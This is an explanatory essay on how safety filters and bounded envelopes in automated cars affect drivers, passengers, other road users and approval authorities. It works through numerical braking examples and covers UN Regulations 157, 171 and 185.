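Safe sets that change with traffic leave the car the least freedom when it is close to danger. With acceleration limits of −4 and 2 m/s², the car's possible positions after two seconds on an empty road span 12 m. If the car is travelling at 25 m/s with a stationary vehicle 80 m ahead, the barrier based on stopping distance reduces that span to about half a metre, because every permitted command is close to full braking. Only someone who can see the stationary vehicle can predict this, so the braking may surprise a driver following behind.

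### Drivers who supervise or take over

A supervising driver mainly needs to know how far the car can go wrong before they can correct it. Suppose the car brakes for no reason and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to press the accelerator. Braking at 3.5 m/s², the car loses 19 km/h in that time, and at 8 m/s² it loses 43 km/h. A fixed limit therefore helps an attentive driver, even one who can't predict when the network will make a mistake.

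UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, relies on the driver's attention. According to EUR-Lex, drivers always remain responsible for controlling the vehicle and must constantly monitor it and its surroundings. The assistance must not impair their control over the vehicle's behaviour.

A bound helps the driver less when the network fails to act. If a car approaches the end of a queue at 25 m/s and the network does not brake, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² has to decide to brake about 90 m before the queue. A filter that waits until the last moment and brakes at 4 m/s² acts at about 80 m. The driver therefore has to decide before finding out whether the filter will act. A careful driver will brake every time, but a less careful one may learn to wait for the filter.

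Under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, the driver does not have to supervise. UNECE states that the active system handles all situations, including failures, in the driver's place. When the driver must take over, the system issues a request and allows about ten seconds. In that time a car covers 167 m at the original speed limit of 60 km/h, and 361 m at the 130 km/h allowed by a later amendment. The regulation, as reproduced by Lexploria, also requires that the system be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond, and that it switch off films and other entertainment on the car's own screens as soon as it issues the request.

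The moment of handover can be hard to predict. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed clearer handover steps for the newest UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The car would announce the handover with a light and a sound or vibration, and strengthen the warning if the driver did not respond. It would release the controls gradually as the driver took over, but could increase its control again if the vehicle's response became unsafe. In that last step the system would filter the driver's commands, so it could resist a deliberate swerve as well as prevent a clumsy one.

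### Passengers and rapid switching

Passengers often cannot see what a filter is responding to, but they feel every change in acceleration. Comfort limits keep each change small but do not prevent a filter from switching on and off near the edge of the safe set, a problem that Hobbs and colleagues call chatter.

A simple RSS filter shows how chatter arises. Two cars travel at 30 m/s, exactly the 103 m apart that the cautious values require. The rear car's network accelerates at 2 m/s² whenever the filter allows. The filter brakes at 4 m/s² as soon as the gap is too short and releases the brakes as soon as it is long enough. At this speed, slowing by 1 m/s shortens the required gap by about 9 m. A tenth of a second of braking reduces the speed by 0.4 m/s and the required gap by 3.6 m, and two tenths of a second of acceleration reverse both changes. The filter therefore brakes about three times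 a second, although the car's average speed hardly changes.

Engineers can slow the switching by making the filter brake until the gap is, say, 10 m longer than required. The car then brakes for about 0.3 seconds and accelerates for about 0.6, so it still lurches roughly once a second.

A barrier function with the same required distance removes the switching. If *h* is the gap minus the required distance, then near 30 m/s

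d*h*/d*t* ≈ *v*_f − *v*_r − 9*u*,

where *u* is the rear car's acceleration. At the edge of the safe set *h* is zero, and the barrier condition requires d*h*/d*t* to be zero or more. With equal speeds, this allows any *u* up to zero. The filter changes the network's 2 m/s² to 0, and the car follows at a steady speed.

### Filters that act too late

A filter can also be abrupt because it acts one step late. The theory behind the least restrictive filters assumes that they can switch the instant the car reaches the boundary of the unsafe states, but a real computer checks only at intervals, so the car may cross the boundary between checks.

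Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, calculates the safety margin that engineers often set by trial and error. The method expands the unsafe set to include every state from which the worst possible command and disturbance could bring the vehicle into the original set within one step. The safety filter acts when the vehicle enters this larger set.

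Borquez tested the method on a simulated robot that moved at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles. Its ordinary controller steered it toward the goal and ignored the obstacles, so safety depended entirely on the filter. The table covers 100 runs for each setting. The overlap is the median distance the robot moved into an obstacle zone.

| Time between updates | Safe runs, original boundary | Safe runs, expanded boundary | Overlap, original | Overlap, expanded |
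|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 | 16 mm | 8 mm |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 | 28 mm | 6 mm |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 | 36 mm | 16 mm |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 | 46 mm | 12 mm |

Acting one step earlier prevented most collisions, but at least 14% of runs still failed. Borquez explains that the fallback also acts in steps, while the calculation assumes that it can adjust continuously. The expanded filter did better with longer intervals, probably because a longer step produces a larger margin. The simulation had perfect sensors and an exact model of the robot's motion, so the failures came from timing and calculation. Real roads add disturbances to sensing and grip.

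The same effect is larger in a car, which moves much further between checks. A car travelling at 25 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² needs 78 m to stop. If the filter checks when the car is just beyond that distance and lets it hold its speed for another tenth of a second, the car brakes 2.5 m too late and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The filter has to act at 82 m to allow for one more step in which the network accelerates the car at 2 m/s².

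Those extra 4 m make the stop safe but no gentler, because the filter still applies the brakes fully. Limiting the jerk to 5 m/s³ would make the braking build up over 0.8 seconds and add about 10 m to the stopping distance. Braking at 2 m/s² instead of 4 would add 78 m. A smoother filter therefore intervenes more often when it doesn't need to.

### Other road users

People outside the car can't see its envelope, and few would know its numerical limits. They predict what a car will do from its speed, position and lights, and from what drivers usually do in that place. The European Commission's guidelines on exemptions for automated vehicles require that the vehicle not cause foreseeable and preventable accidents, and separately require "predictable and careful behaviour" and appropriate interaction with other road users.

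The example of a pedestrian waiting at a crossing shows why the second requirement is needed. A car 40 m away is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and will stop at the crossing. If it starts braking now, it needs only 1.25 m/s², and after two seconds the pedestrian can see that it has slowed to 27 km/h. If its network holds the speed until a filter brakes at 4 m/s², the car is still travelling at 36 km/h after two seconds and begins to slow only 12.5 m from the crossing. In both cases the car stops in the same place and stays within the same limits, but only in the first does it slow early enough for the pedestrian to tell that it will stop.

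Drivers have similar expectations about gaps. A driver already in the Aachen roundabout who expected human behaviour would not be ready for a car to pull out as late as the networks did, even if the filter had correctly calculated that there was room.

The new UN rules also prohibit unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to clarify that normal interaction is allowed even when others have to adapt their speed, such as when a car joins from a slip road, slows for traffic lights or waits to turn across traffic. An envelope that never made anyone else slow down could leave a car waiting at the end of a busy slip road.

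Signals can convey information that a car's motion does not. In October 2026, Japan proposed requirements for a marker lamp that shows when a car is driving itself, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The lamp would shine steadily at the front and rear and go off while an indicator on the same side is in use. In surveys in Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany, about 70% of respondents wanted to be able to tell from outside a car whether it was driving itself.

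The surveys measure what people want, not whether the lamp would help them predict what the car will do. The lamp shows who is driving, but people would still have to learn how such cars behave. That would be difficult if cars with the same lamp kept very different distances from other road users, as the choice of RSS values allows.

Driving habits are also harder to test than limits. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomed a draft EU act's requirement for anticipatory behaviour, such as slowing down before a hazard develops, but objected that the draft does not include an explicit test of that behaviour.

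### What an approval authority can check

The claim that commands stay within a fixed bound is the easiest to check. An authority can send extreme commands to the part of the car that enforces the limits and measure what reaches the steering and brakes. It can test the acceleration and jerk limits in UN Regulations 79 and 171 this way.

Regulation 157 has wider requirements, including that the system must not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, and no track test covers all of these. The UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* lists the evidence that authorities use to check the system's general behaviour: an audit of the safety documents, a declaration by the manufacturer and a demonstration drive on real roads. A demonstration drive can reveal recurring faults, such as late braking at junctions, but is unlikely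 to include a fallback that the car uses once in a thousand hours.

The UN's newest rules, for fully self-driving vehicles, move further away from numerical limits. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as built around a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The draft set no general numerical performance requirements and prescribed no technology. The vehicle's driving must not cause a collision, and the vehicle must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human.

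These rules therefore do not require a filter or a safe set, but a manufacturer can use one in its safety case. The manufacturer could prove that no command outside the set reaches the brakes, and would then have to show separately that the set is adequate throughout the operational design domain. The rules may still include some specific figures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a proposal from May to enter a deceleration of 4 m/s² alongside a fallback in a table in one of the annexes, but this entry would not set a general limit on braking.

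The UN forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), but they are not yet in force as a binding regulation. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 vehicle agreement object. With 62 parties, that would take 13 objections. (WAM reported that the rules would apply within about a month, which does not fit this timetable.)

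The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries in the 1958 agreement will accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for an identical text, Global Technical Regulation 26, under a separate 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. Sidley expects the United States will almost certainly not copy the regulation into national law.

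Regulators have not yet decided how to check some of the requirements. In papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the United Kingdom pointed out that parts of Regulation 185 have no matching assessment. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to inspect, reproduce or trace after an accident. It suggested that regulators first identify the issues and then consider whether such systems need their own requirements. A new working group has until January 2029 to propose changes, but its mandate calls for performance-based, technology-neutral rules. The group could more easily demand better evidence from makers of end-to-end systems than require a particular kind of filter.

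The car industry's own guidance takes a similar approach. ISO/PAS 8800, published by the International Organization for Standardization in December 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It extends older standards, which deal with faulty electronics and with functions that fall short even when nothing is broken, to errors in learned components. Developers have to argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a filter can support that argument. The specification is not a law and does not set maximum values for steering or braking. NVIDIA's Halos SAFE tools help manufacturers collect this kind of evidence, although Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* notes that the tools are not a certification in themselves.

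The European Union assesses fully automated vehicles using both performance tests and the manufacturer's documents on safety risks. According to EUR-Lex, the systems are too complex for performance tests alone.

Authorities can also check behaviour after approval. The European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883), and time to collision did so about 83% of the time (0.832). Many filters already calculate these quantities, so a manufacturer could report them with little extra work. But crashes are so rare that most of the moments such a measure flags would still be harmless.

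### Abrupt stops within known limits

Supporters of filters can accept that some interventions are abrupt and still argue that a bounded car is easier to plan for than an unbounded one. A stop within known limits has a known worst case that engineers can design traffic around, whereas an error by an unbounded network might be anything the car is physically able to do.

Limiting how hard a car can brake helps the driver behind. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², that driver needs a gap of about 14 m when a filter limits the front car's braking to 4 m/s². If an unbounded network wrongly brakes at 8 m/s², the driver needs 51 m, slightly more than a two-second headway. The driver benefits from the limit even without knowing about it. But the same limit would lengthen the front car's stop in a real emergency, so designers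 have to weigh the room it gives the driver behind against the room the front car needs to stop.

The argument also depends on how often the filter acts unnecessarily. Suppose an unbounded network would make a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and a filter prevents all these errors but brakes hard for no reason once in 100 hours. People around the car would experience a hundred needless stops for every error the filter prevents. They might still be safer, but most of the surprising behaviour they saw would come from the filter. The new UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles continuously after launch, which would let them count both kinds of event.
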